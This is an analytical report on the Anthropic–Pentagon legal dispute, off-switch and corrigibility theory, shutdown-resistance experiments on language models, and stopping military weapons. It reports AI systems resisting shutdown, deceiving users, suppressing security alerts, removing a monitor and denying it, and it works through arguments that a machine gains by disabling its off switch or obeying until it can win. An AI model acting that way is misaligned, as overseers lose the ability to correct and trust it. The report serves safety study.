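| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
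| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it arose from the contract dispute |
| Effect | Permanent injunction | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had provisionally blocked the measures in March. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she described the dispute as one over whether the department or a private company decides what AI can safely do. In August she found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no proper hearing beforehand, and had misused the law. Anthropic could not access a deployed model, and the Pentagon and cloud providers tested each new version before use. By then the government had largely dropped its claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might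 supply a "poisoned" update. However, Lin rejected the argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war to spare one company a financial loss. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to do certain things, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company's motives did not matter to the court, which looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label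 Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin had given less weight to what appear to be the same incidents. The researchers had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation. So the evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything is weak, but the Washington court needed only the undisputed fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests.

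Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now treat any contractor as a risk for enforcing limits it disliked, even if the limits were lawful and enforced in good faith. This matters for machines that refuse unlawful orders, because a supplier would have to train them to refuse. Katsas wrote of functions that the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary". If the department also judges which orders are lawful, a supplier who disagrees faces the same risk as Anthropic did.

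Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a company that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about a tool they depend on. Seventeen former national security officials disagree in a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They say the Pentagon decided first and found its reasons later, and that developers will stop building in safeguards if any safeguard can bring a designation.

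Both rulings stand for now because they concern different laws, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. The Pentagon said in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

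Neither court decided whether AI should control weapons or watch citizens. A supplier can still refuse to sell, but that doesn't prevent these uses if another supplier is willing. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of Anthropic's exclusion. It says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a message to his staff, though he was hardly neutral about a rival. The wording may also allow a model to find targets while another program directs the weapon. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the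 highest-risk military uses of AI, which would bind its competitors as well.

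## Would a machine with an aim to dominate resist correction?

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon feared that a supplier might disable a model during an operation. An army must also worry about a machine that carries on when its own officers want it to stop. Whether a machine has a reason to carry on depends on its aim and how certain it is of that aim. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a very simple version of the problem, with one human, one robot and one switch.

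The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It has a plan and moves first. It can bypass the human and carry out the plan at once, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the human what it intends and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the plan has a 70 per cent chance of gaining the human 10 points and a 30 per cent chance of losing her 20.

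| The robot's move | If the plan is good (0.7) | If the plan is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Letting the human decide is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she allows a good plan and stops a bad one. So the robot leaves the switch alone because doing so serves its own goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the robot's other moves, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad.

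### Machines that are sure of their goal

Now suppose the machine has a goal of its own and no doubts about it. Carrying out its plan at once is worth 10 to the machine. If it waits, there is a 30 per cent chance that the operator will switch it off, so waiting is worth only 7, and the machine acts. The operator's decision gives it no information about what is worth doing, so it treats her only as a risk to the plan.

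A robot that means well can also resist correction. If it is certain that it knows what the human wants, it has a reason to let her decide whether to switch it off only if she never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

The more confident the robot is, the fewer human mistakes it can tolerate. In the first example, waiting remains the best choice unless the human chooses wrongly more than about 46 per cent of the time. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, the limit drops to about 2 per cent, and few tired officers would err that rarely. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human sometimes errs, a machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

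Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, extends the argument to any goal a machine holds as settled, meaning that the machine sees no value in human correction, either as evidence about the goal or as a way to catch its own errors. Such a machine can expect to achieve less if people might overrule it, as long as its goal does not depend on those people's welfare.

A goal of making people happy gives only partial protection. It rules out killing everybody, but the machine could still make sure that nobody ever uses the override, by persuading people not to or by becoming indispensable. If the goal counts the welfare of a million people equally, and a hundred of them can overrule the machine, ruining the lives of all hundred would reduce total welfare by at most one ten-thousandth. A slightly larger gain elsewhere would outweigh that loss.

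Gallow found no general bias towards survival among randomly chosen desires. In response, Clark concedes that the argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. It doesn't predict that a particular machine will resist. I think this concession is more significant than it seems, since people would probably notice and punish most attempts to capture a hundred overseers.

### If the operator counts as an opponent

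None of this requires an aim to dominate. What such an aim would add is an inference from its definition, not an experimental result.

If the operator is one of the people whose power the machine is meant to reduce, removing her switch is part of the goal as well as a precaution. Suppose the machine scores 10 for carrying out its plan, as before, and 2 for leaving the operator without a switch. If the chance of shutdown is 30 per cent, disabling the switch has an expected score of 12 and waiting has one of 7. Even if the operator would never press the switch, disabling it scores 12 and waiting scores 10.

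Unlike the coffee robot, a machine with an aim to dominate would have a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody was ever going to press it. A sincere promise from its operator not to press the switch would not remove that reason, because her being able to press it at all conflicts with the machine's aim. The same goes for her passwords, her right to retrain the machine and her ability to call a technician.

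A machine could resist correction without openly defying its operator. While she is stronger, a machine that fights her would probably lose everything, so it may do better to obey until it can win. So if a machine behaves well when it couldn't have won, we can infer little about what it would do later.

If the goal counts only the enemy's power, as an army would presumably want, the inference fails, because the operator's switch isn't part of that power and the machine scores nothing for removing it. But the machine still has the ordinary instrumental reason to resist being switched off. It can't weaken anyone while it is off, so 10 is still better than 7. That reason would be strongest when the army wanted to stop before crushing its opponent, such as to accept a ceasefire.

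### LeCun's four remedies

In his 2019 exchange with Russell, LeCun offered several remedies for a machine with a badly chosen objective. A machine that aims to dominate is a harder test of those remedies.

One remedy is to give machines tasks that end. This works for a drone sent to attack one gas station, but domination has no natural end point, because a ruler has to keep power as well as win it. A builder could still set an end date, or make the machine care little about the distant future. The second idea has some theoretical support, since the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence its shutdown button.

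Suppose a machine gets 1 point for each day in power, and each day counts for 10 per cent less than the day before. All its days in power are then worth 10 points together, so it would give up as many as 10 points to avoid shutdown. If each day counts for only 1 per cent less, it would give up as many as 100. A machine that aims to dominate would therefore be easier to stop if it gave less weight to the future, but it would also be worse at ruling.

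Safeguard terms are LeCun's main remedy. In the example where acting is worth 10 and waiting 7, a 4-point penalty is enough to deter the machine from disabling the switch. If acting is worth 100 and waiting 70, the machine gains 30 by disabling the switch, so the same penalty no longer deters it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes ranking shutdown commands strictly above every other task, so that no plan could be valuable enough to outweigh one.

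The difficulty then lies in wording the rule. A rule against damaging the switch doesn't stop the machine from talking the operator out of pressing it. Richard Mallah, another participant in the exchange, objected that there are too many such caveats to write them all into an objective. A broader rule, against anything that makes shutdown less likely, might keep the machine from ever getting to its task. If protecting the switch strictly outranks the task, the smallest gain in protection beats any progress on the task, so the machine might spend all its time guarding the switch.

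LeCun also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives. If he is right, the coffee robot is less worrying than Russell thought, but a machine whose builder has hardwired it to dominate is more worrying.

The third remedy is to keep the objective editable. LeCun saw it as a great advantage that engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas we can shape people's behaviour only from outside, through laws and education. This is largely true of present language models, because the developer holds the files. OpenAI needed only 35 training steps to repair its insecure-code model.

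A machine that aims to dominate has a reason to stop people from editing its objective, because becoming less interested in power would be a loss by its present goal. An editable objective therefore helps only if the machine can't stop the edit and the edit works. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a Washington think tank's working paper on AI in national security, gives reasons to doubt both. Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared, and safety training did not remove the behaviour. If a model managed to copy itself to outside computers, its operators would lose most of their ability to change it or shut it down.

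As a last line of defence, LeCun proposed a second machine built only to neutralise the first. He said the second machine would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. He compared such guardians to police with authority over AI systems but not people. Bengio understood Russell to be worried that guardians would make matters worse, since they would have weapons and could also have the wrong goals.

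I think the condition about computing resources is the weak point. A state that wanted a dominating machine would hardly give an equal share of its computers to a machine for stopping it. A guardian also has to be willing to act. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users who asked them to delete another model.

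### Designs without a reason to resist

Other researchers have tried to design goals that give a machine no reason to resist. The best-known approach, used in the off-switch game, is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with too much uncertainty is useless, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their model also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, use them to learn what people want and then decide for itself.

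Another difficulty arises when the machine knows things the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files. The code works with either an old operating system or a new one. The assistant knows which, but only the human knows which system her computer runs. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely.

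| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best rule is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs code for the old system without asking, and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to 1.75. So it is best for both of them if the assistant sometimes bypasses the human, even though she is perfectly rational and they have the same goal. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. An army would meet this problem often, since a machine with many sensors will usually have information its officer lacks.

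Uncertainty about what someone wants can make a machine accept correction only if the machine is trying to serve that person. A machine unsure of what its dictator wanted would let the dictator switch it off, but it would still help to dominate everyone else. A machine whose final goal was its own power would have no reason to treat anybody's decision as guidance.

Indifference to shutdown is an older idea. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI then has a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosion happens. In the example above, the machine expects 10 points if it carries on and none if the operator switches it off. If it receives 10 points in compensation whenever she switches it off, it gains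 nothing by stopping her.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) wanted more than indifference, because an indifferent machine has no reason to report a fault if the wire to its switch comes loose. And if a machine counts its operator as an opponent, the compensation doesn't remove its reason to resist. Waiting is now worth 10, but disabling the switch is still worth 12, because the machine gets 2 points for the operator's loss of power whether or not she would press the switch. The builder would also have to take her off the list of opponents.

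A related design makes the machine neutral about how long it runs. It prefers one course of action to another only if both last equally long. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins nearly as well as possible for each run length and chose between the lengths almost at random.

Thorstad points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent that is neutral about how long it runs can achieve much less. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or a hundred in a long one. An ordinary agent takes the long run and gets a hundred, while a neutral agent picks either with equal chance and averages about fifty. That would be a serious drawback for many uses, and a commander might find it hard to accept a machine that was indifferent between a two-hour patrol and a five-hour one.

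Thorstad also doubts that such measures are needed, because being asked to stop changes the situation. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Likewise, a machine that cares about people would take an urgent request to shut down as a sign that carrying on might be disastrous. This is a fair criticism of theorems that leave out the request. But it doesn't help with a machine that aims to dominate, which would take the request only as evidence that someone was still able to make it.

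Designers could also build a machine whose aim is to be shut down, an approach Goldstein and Robinson defend in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). If such a machine escaped human control, it would shut itself down, which would harm no one and would warn its makers of what it could do. Soares and colleagues had already raised the main difficulty, that the machine has a reason to manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem isn't so serious. I'd worry more about an armed machine, since shooting at its own side might be the quickest way to get them to switch it off.

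Hudson's paper describes a way to convert nearly any goal into one that accepts changes. The machine considers only its current action, and rates each option by the reward it would expect if it could block all changes with no penalty. Since the rating already assumes that no change will occur, blocking one does not raise an action's rating. Hudson found that this led to corrigible behaviour in grid worlds and in language models given the method in their prompt.

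*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that another design is exactly corrigible in a single round of the game that Garber and colleagues studied. If the machine learns the parts of the design imperfectly, the chance that it breaks a safety rule stays below a limit that depends on the size of the errors. It is uncertain how small those errors would be in a large trained model, because fine-tuning has changed such models unpredictably.

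### What language models do when told to stop

As far as anyone knows, nobody gave the models in the following tests an aim to dominate. The tests can show whether ordinary models resist shutdown while working on a task, which is Russell's coffee problem.

In the best-known tests, from 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research had thirteen models solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

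A developer would naturally put such an instruction in the system prompt, which takes priority over whatever a user types. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that putting it there made most of the models more likely to resist. A sentence in a prompt is one more thing for the model to take into account, unlike the safeguard terms LeCun had in mind, which have a fixed weight in the objective.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models' instructions simply didn't make clear which one took priority. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter measure that counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. With the original instructions, the model complied at once in only 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. A warning that a shutdown might come, and that the model must allow it, raised this to 84 per cent. When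 the instructions made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths, and explained how to comply, the figure was 100 per cent.

Compliance stayed at 100 per cent when the model also learned that its makers would wipe it and replace it with a newer one, a situation in which one would expect a survival drive to appear. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied every time if the shutdown came after they had handed in their answers. LeCun was therefore right to the extent that the resistance ended when the task did.

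The DeepMind team doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere. The models may also have detected that they were being tested. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply under the original instructions, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown was part of the puzzle.

A commenter on the post objected to the word "ambiguity", arguing that the model sees that shutdown would get in the way of its goal and, for now, just gives explicit instructions more weight. Developers would then have to write a new instruction for every unwanted shortcut, and wouldn't think of them all. One of the researchers answered that the model was trying to finish the job it had, and that the results need no further explanation. The two seem to agree about what happened but disagree about whether the same reasoning will spread as models learn to plan further ahead, which this experiment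 can't settle.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, Palisade Research also had a language model control a robot dog patrolling a room with a big red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it took steps to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten trials, the true rate for the real robot could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the resistance but did not end it in simulation.

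### Genuine and forged orders to stop

An agent may keep working after being told to stop because it is unsure who gave the order. To address this, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, gave models a tool for checking whether a request came from their operator. They inserted a request to stop at various points in records of agents at work, then looked at what each model did next. They ran 63,000 of these tests in total across seven models.

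With the tool available, the models failed to stop in only 0.8 per cent of tests based on fixing software faults, 1.4 per cent of those based on real programmers' sessions and 3.6 per cent of those based on command-line tasks. Without it, they failed to stop far more often. Biyani and colleagues also planted false requests to stop in the files that the models were reading, which the models should have ignored. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

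| Model | Did not stop, with the tool | Did not stop, without it | Stopped on a false request, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

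Fable 5 appears to resist correction in the second column and to comply fully in the first. Presumably it resisted because the instructions came from strangers, and that caution is useful in a machine that an enemy might try to switch off. Gemini complied readily in the second column, but this is less reassuring because a line in a file could easily stop it from complying.

The tool didn't account for every refusal. In the tests based on real programmers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the refusals came after the model had checked the request and found it genuine. Among refusals with a stated reason, 18.5 per cent may have been slips, because the model agreed to stop but chose the reply that postpones stopping. In about a quarter, the model put the task first. One model's stated reason was that its work was finished but not yet handed in, which does not resemble a bid for power.

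The request was only a message in a recorded history, so the tests show how a model would reply, not whether it could have kept itself running. *The Law of Stop* also cites a more realistic benchmark of harmless everyday scenarios, in which resisting shutdown was among the least common motives for misbehaviour, at roughly 16 per cent.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

People can correct a machine only if they notice something is wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened systems that monitor for misbehaviour. Both happened during internal coding jobs, and the company did not rank them among its most severe incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

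On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic alerts to the security team because it took an earlier instruction not to send messages to cover the alerts too. Three days later, OpenAI found that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a monitor while moving a program, then told its user that it had not removed it. In both cases, the agent considered whether to keep the monitoring, then treated a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that OpenAI had seen several cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

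OpenAI thinks this could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence but says it has no satisfying explanation yet, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI is testing whether its models tend to avoid oversight and look for reasons to justify it. Reading its instructions too broadly would explain the agent's behavior in the first case well enough. The false denial in the second is harder to explain as over-persistence, though models also make false statements about their work when nothing is at stake. Neither case suggests an aim to dominate, but they show that an agent can weaken its own supervision during an ordinary job, on a real company's systems and without a researcher setting it a dilemma.

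### Correcting a military model

Military systems have always failed occasionally. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. CNAS argues that misalignment is a different kind of fault from unreliability. More capability improves an unreliable targeting system, but if the system has learned to aim at the wrong things, it gets better at hitting them and may work against attempts to correct it.

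CNAS gives several reasons why misalignment could be more likely in military use. War produces situations that training did not cover, and an enemy creates some of them on purpose. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas armed forces need them to keep secrets, deceive opponents and sometimes use force, but only when authorised. The models' training data also includes many stories in which military AI turns on its operators, and there is some evidence that such stories influence behaviour. The last reason seems to me the most speculative.

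The fault could also be hard to find. In some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting it was being tested more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with under 10 per cent for the model before it. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more. CNAS warns buyers against penalising a model for openly reasoning about misconduct, because developers might respond by training the model to hide that reasoning.

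One of CNAS's examples bears directly on an army that wants its machine to dominate only the enemy. An agent learned to run through obstacle courses to reach a coin, which during training always lay at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right anyway. Suppose an army trains a machine in exercises where everyone who gets in its way is an enemy. The machine could learn to weaken enemies, or to weaken whoever gets in its way, and its score in the exercises would be the same. The difference would show only when one of its own officers tried to stop it. (This is my extension of the example. CNAS doesn't discuss machines that anyone has built to dominate.)

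CNAS recommends that agencies run exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators, to test whether the agencies' controls would catch and contain it. It also recommends that they buy models from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's. Research on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave is still limited, and CNAS asks the government to pay for test environments realistic enough to find out.

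## Can a fighting machine be stopped in wartime, and do the rules require it?

War can make a machine hard to stop, whatever its aims. Unlike the language models in the shutdown tests, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia could not receive an order to stop, because it had no antenna. Nothing in its software resisted correction. Its makers had left out the radio, probably because Ukrainian jamming would have made it unreliable.

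### Losing the link

An army jams a radio link by broadcasting noise on the same frequency until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. Jamming is often worst close to the target, which is one reason developers let software finish the attack. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war in Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds. If the link is down during that time, the software can continue the attack but the operator cannot call it off.

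To keep a link open despite jamming, both sides in Ukraine use drones that unspool a thin glass fibre behind them, carrying a signal which jammers can't block. But the fibre can snag or break, it limits how far the drone can fly, and the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries. Keeping a link open is harder under water, because seawater absorbs most radio signals within a few metres. A submerged drone has to surface to receive new orders or rely on sound, which carries very little information.

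### Missiles that nobody can call back

The United States decided long ago not to put an off switch on its nuclear missiles. Once a Minuteman III has left its silo, nobody can turn it back or order it to destroy itself, although it may take about half an hour to reach its target. An off switch is technically feasible, because the Air Force adds a device to the same missile for test launches from California that lets safety officers blow it up in flight. They used it in November 2023 when a test went wrong over the Pacific.

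The usual reason for leaving the device off the armed missiles is that an enemy might use it. Anyone who stole the code, or bribed someone who had it, could destroy every missile in flight with one broadcast. The device could also go off by accident and destroy its missile. Some people add that a president who thought a launch could be undone might order one more readily.

The physicist Sherman Frankel disagreed in 1990, arguing in the journal *Science & Global Security* that the danger of an accidental or unauthorised launch of even a few missiles justified fitting the device. Cryptography has since improved. A weapon can carry a key that lets it check an order but not write one, so an enemy who captures the weapon can't use it to forge a stop command. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because someone could still steal the key that signs the orders. A drone unit might accept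 the risk of losing a few hundred cheap drones that way, but a government is unlikely to accept it for the missiles its deterrent depends on.

American bombers on nuclear alert followed the opposite rule. Under a procedure called positive control, crews flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to go on. A missile that receives no signal carries on. The bombers could work this way because they had hours to spare and somewhere to land.

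In its June 2026 memorandum on AI, the White House extended the worry about hostile off switches to software suppliers. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The government can still build its own off switch. But a developer that found a dangerous fault in a model already in military use could not shut the model down itself and would have to persuade the government to act.

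### Speed and numbers

If a missile travelling a kilometre a second is first spotted 20 kilometres away, it arrives 20 seconds later. A person can do little in that time except approve what the computer proposes, so navies and air-defence units have long used guns and missiles that can fire automatically. The Pentagon expects more of war to move at this pace. In its targeting doctrine of April 2026, it predicts that AI will shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", the time between detecting something and firing at it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

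When both sides use fast machines, their reactions to each other can also make a mistake worse. Something similar happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to push share prices down by about 9 per cent within minutes. A five-second pause on a Chicago futures exchange helped to end the fall. The pause worked because it applied to all the traders on the exchange at once. Two opposing armies have no shared authority that can pause them both, and an army that pauses alone gives the other time to act.

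It is also hard to stop many machines at once. A swarm without a leader has no single drone or computer that an operator can switch off to stop the rest, because each drone follows simple rules about what its neighbours are doing. Suppose a hundred drones each have a 95 per cent chance of receiving an order to stop, independently of one another. On average, five will miss it and carry on, and the chance that all hundred stop is 0.6 per cent. Drones that pass messages along could relay the order to those that missed it, but they would relay a forged order just as quickly. Russia's V2U drones seem to coordinate by visual markings, so it is not obvious how they could pass on an order to stop.

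### The Patriot and the Oerlikon

Three accidents from the 2000s show how little time people may have to intervene. Two involved the Patriot, an American air-defence system whose computer tracks and identifies objects in the air and can fire on its own or wait for its crew. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot's computer mistook a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait for a missile diving at the battery. The Tornado's identification signal was apparently not working. The battery was also still waiting for equipment to connect it properly to its headquarters, where someone might have caught the mistake. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

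Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which prevented the system from firing by itself. On 2 April another battery saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, though there was none. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution, and nobody gave an order to fire. But the system was set to fire automatically, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready, killing Nathan White, an American Navy pilot.

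In the first case, a person in the loop approved the mistake. In the second, standby had served as an off switch until somebody took the system out of standby without realising what the computer would do next. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised a largely automatic procedure and crews who had learned to trust the software. The procedure was meant for heavy missile attacks. But in this war the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

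The third accident happened in October 2007 at Lohatlha, a South African army training ground. A twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun jammed during an exercise, then swung round and fired along a line of neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. Early press reports blamed a computer fault and described the gun emptying its magazines while an officer tried to shut it down. Later accounts blame a mechanical failure and put the burst at 15 to 20 shells, which such a gun fires in about a second. If they are right, no computer chose the targets. In both versions, nobody stopped the gun before it finished its burst or ran out of shells.

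By comparison, OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That is quick for a company, but in that time the Oerlikon could have fired about 640 shells, more than it had, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would have covered nearly a kilometre. OpenAI also owns the computers and the network, and nobody is jamming its orders. The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and the Tornado's crew died because nobody noticed the error in time to give one.

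### Disarming in the middle of a battle

A commander who can order a weapon to shut down may still decide not to. For example, forty armed drones might be holding a road while infantry retreat along it when their software starts mistaking ambulances for army trucks. Grounding the drones would let the enemy's armour come down the road, but if they keep flying they may destroy more ambulances. Cutting the power to a factory robot usually makes it safe for everybody, but a weapon that is protecting people has no such safe state.

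Commanders faced the same difficulty after the Tornado shootdown. A Patriot on standby is less dangerous to friendly aircraft but also less useful against missiles. The army accepted that risk when the enemy had few missiles left to fire, and might have chosen differently under a heavy barrage.

Narrower stops help. An operator could remove trucks from the list of targets and leave tanks on it, or forbid attacks on one stretch of road. A force that runs two different programs could ground the faulty half and keep the rest flying. But each requires more equipment, more training and a working link, and someone has to work out what has gone wrong while the battle continues. The problem returns when the two sides try to end the war. Neither will want to ground its drones first, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a parked drone has been disarmed or is on standby.

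### Machines that stop by themselves

Most current weapons stop fairly soon without any order. A small quadcopter's battery lasts well under an hour, and a drone that explodes on its target attacks only once. Larger machines break down and need mechanics. People can therefore usually outlast a fighting machine that nobody can switch off, which for now is probably the best reason not to fear one. It could still harm people nearby before it stops, and outlasting it would be harder if machines could recharge, rearm and repair one another.

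A simple land mine needs no fuel, so it can kill someone decades after the war it was laid for. Governments have responded with rules that require certain weapons to stop working on their own. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them, and torpedoes to become harmless if they missed. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons, requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. No more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

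Designers can do something similar for a drone or a ground robot by making it stop fighting after a set time, when it leaves its assigned area, or when it loses its operators' signal. But the enemy can exploit each of these limits.

| What runs out | What an enemy can do | What it costs in battle |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel or ammunition | Hide and wait | Nothing extra, because every weapon already has this limit |
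| Time | Wait for a shorter period | The weapon may give up just before a target appears |
| Area | Cross the boundary, or send false position signals | Targets escape, and the weapon needs a reliable way to know where it is |
| Signal | Jam it | The weapon fails wherever jamming is strong, which is often where the army needs it |

The signal is the most burdensome of these limits and also the only one that lets people change their minds after launch. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones and the enemy jams 400 of them. In 2 per cent of cases the army wants its drone back, perhaps because a bus has stopped beside the target. If jammed drones carry on, the army fails to recall 8 that it wanted to stop, whereas if they give up, it loses 392 attacks that it wanted to finish. Giving up is therefore the better choice only if the army considers one unstoppable attack at least 49 times as bad as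 one lost attack. The amount of jamming doesn't change that ratio, though drones that give up when jammed would encourage the enemy to jam more.

An army attacking trucks in an empty field will probably let its drones carry on. Near a town, or with a much larger warhead, it may accept a trade-off of 49 to 1. A time limit and a boundary require less sacrifice than a signal, and they are hard to oppose on military grounds unless targets are rare or move a lot.

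The weapon also needs a safe way to stop. A drone that falls to the ground leaves a live warhead there, and one that flies home may lead the enemy to its crew.

### What the American directive requires

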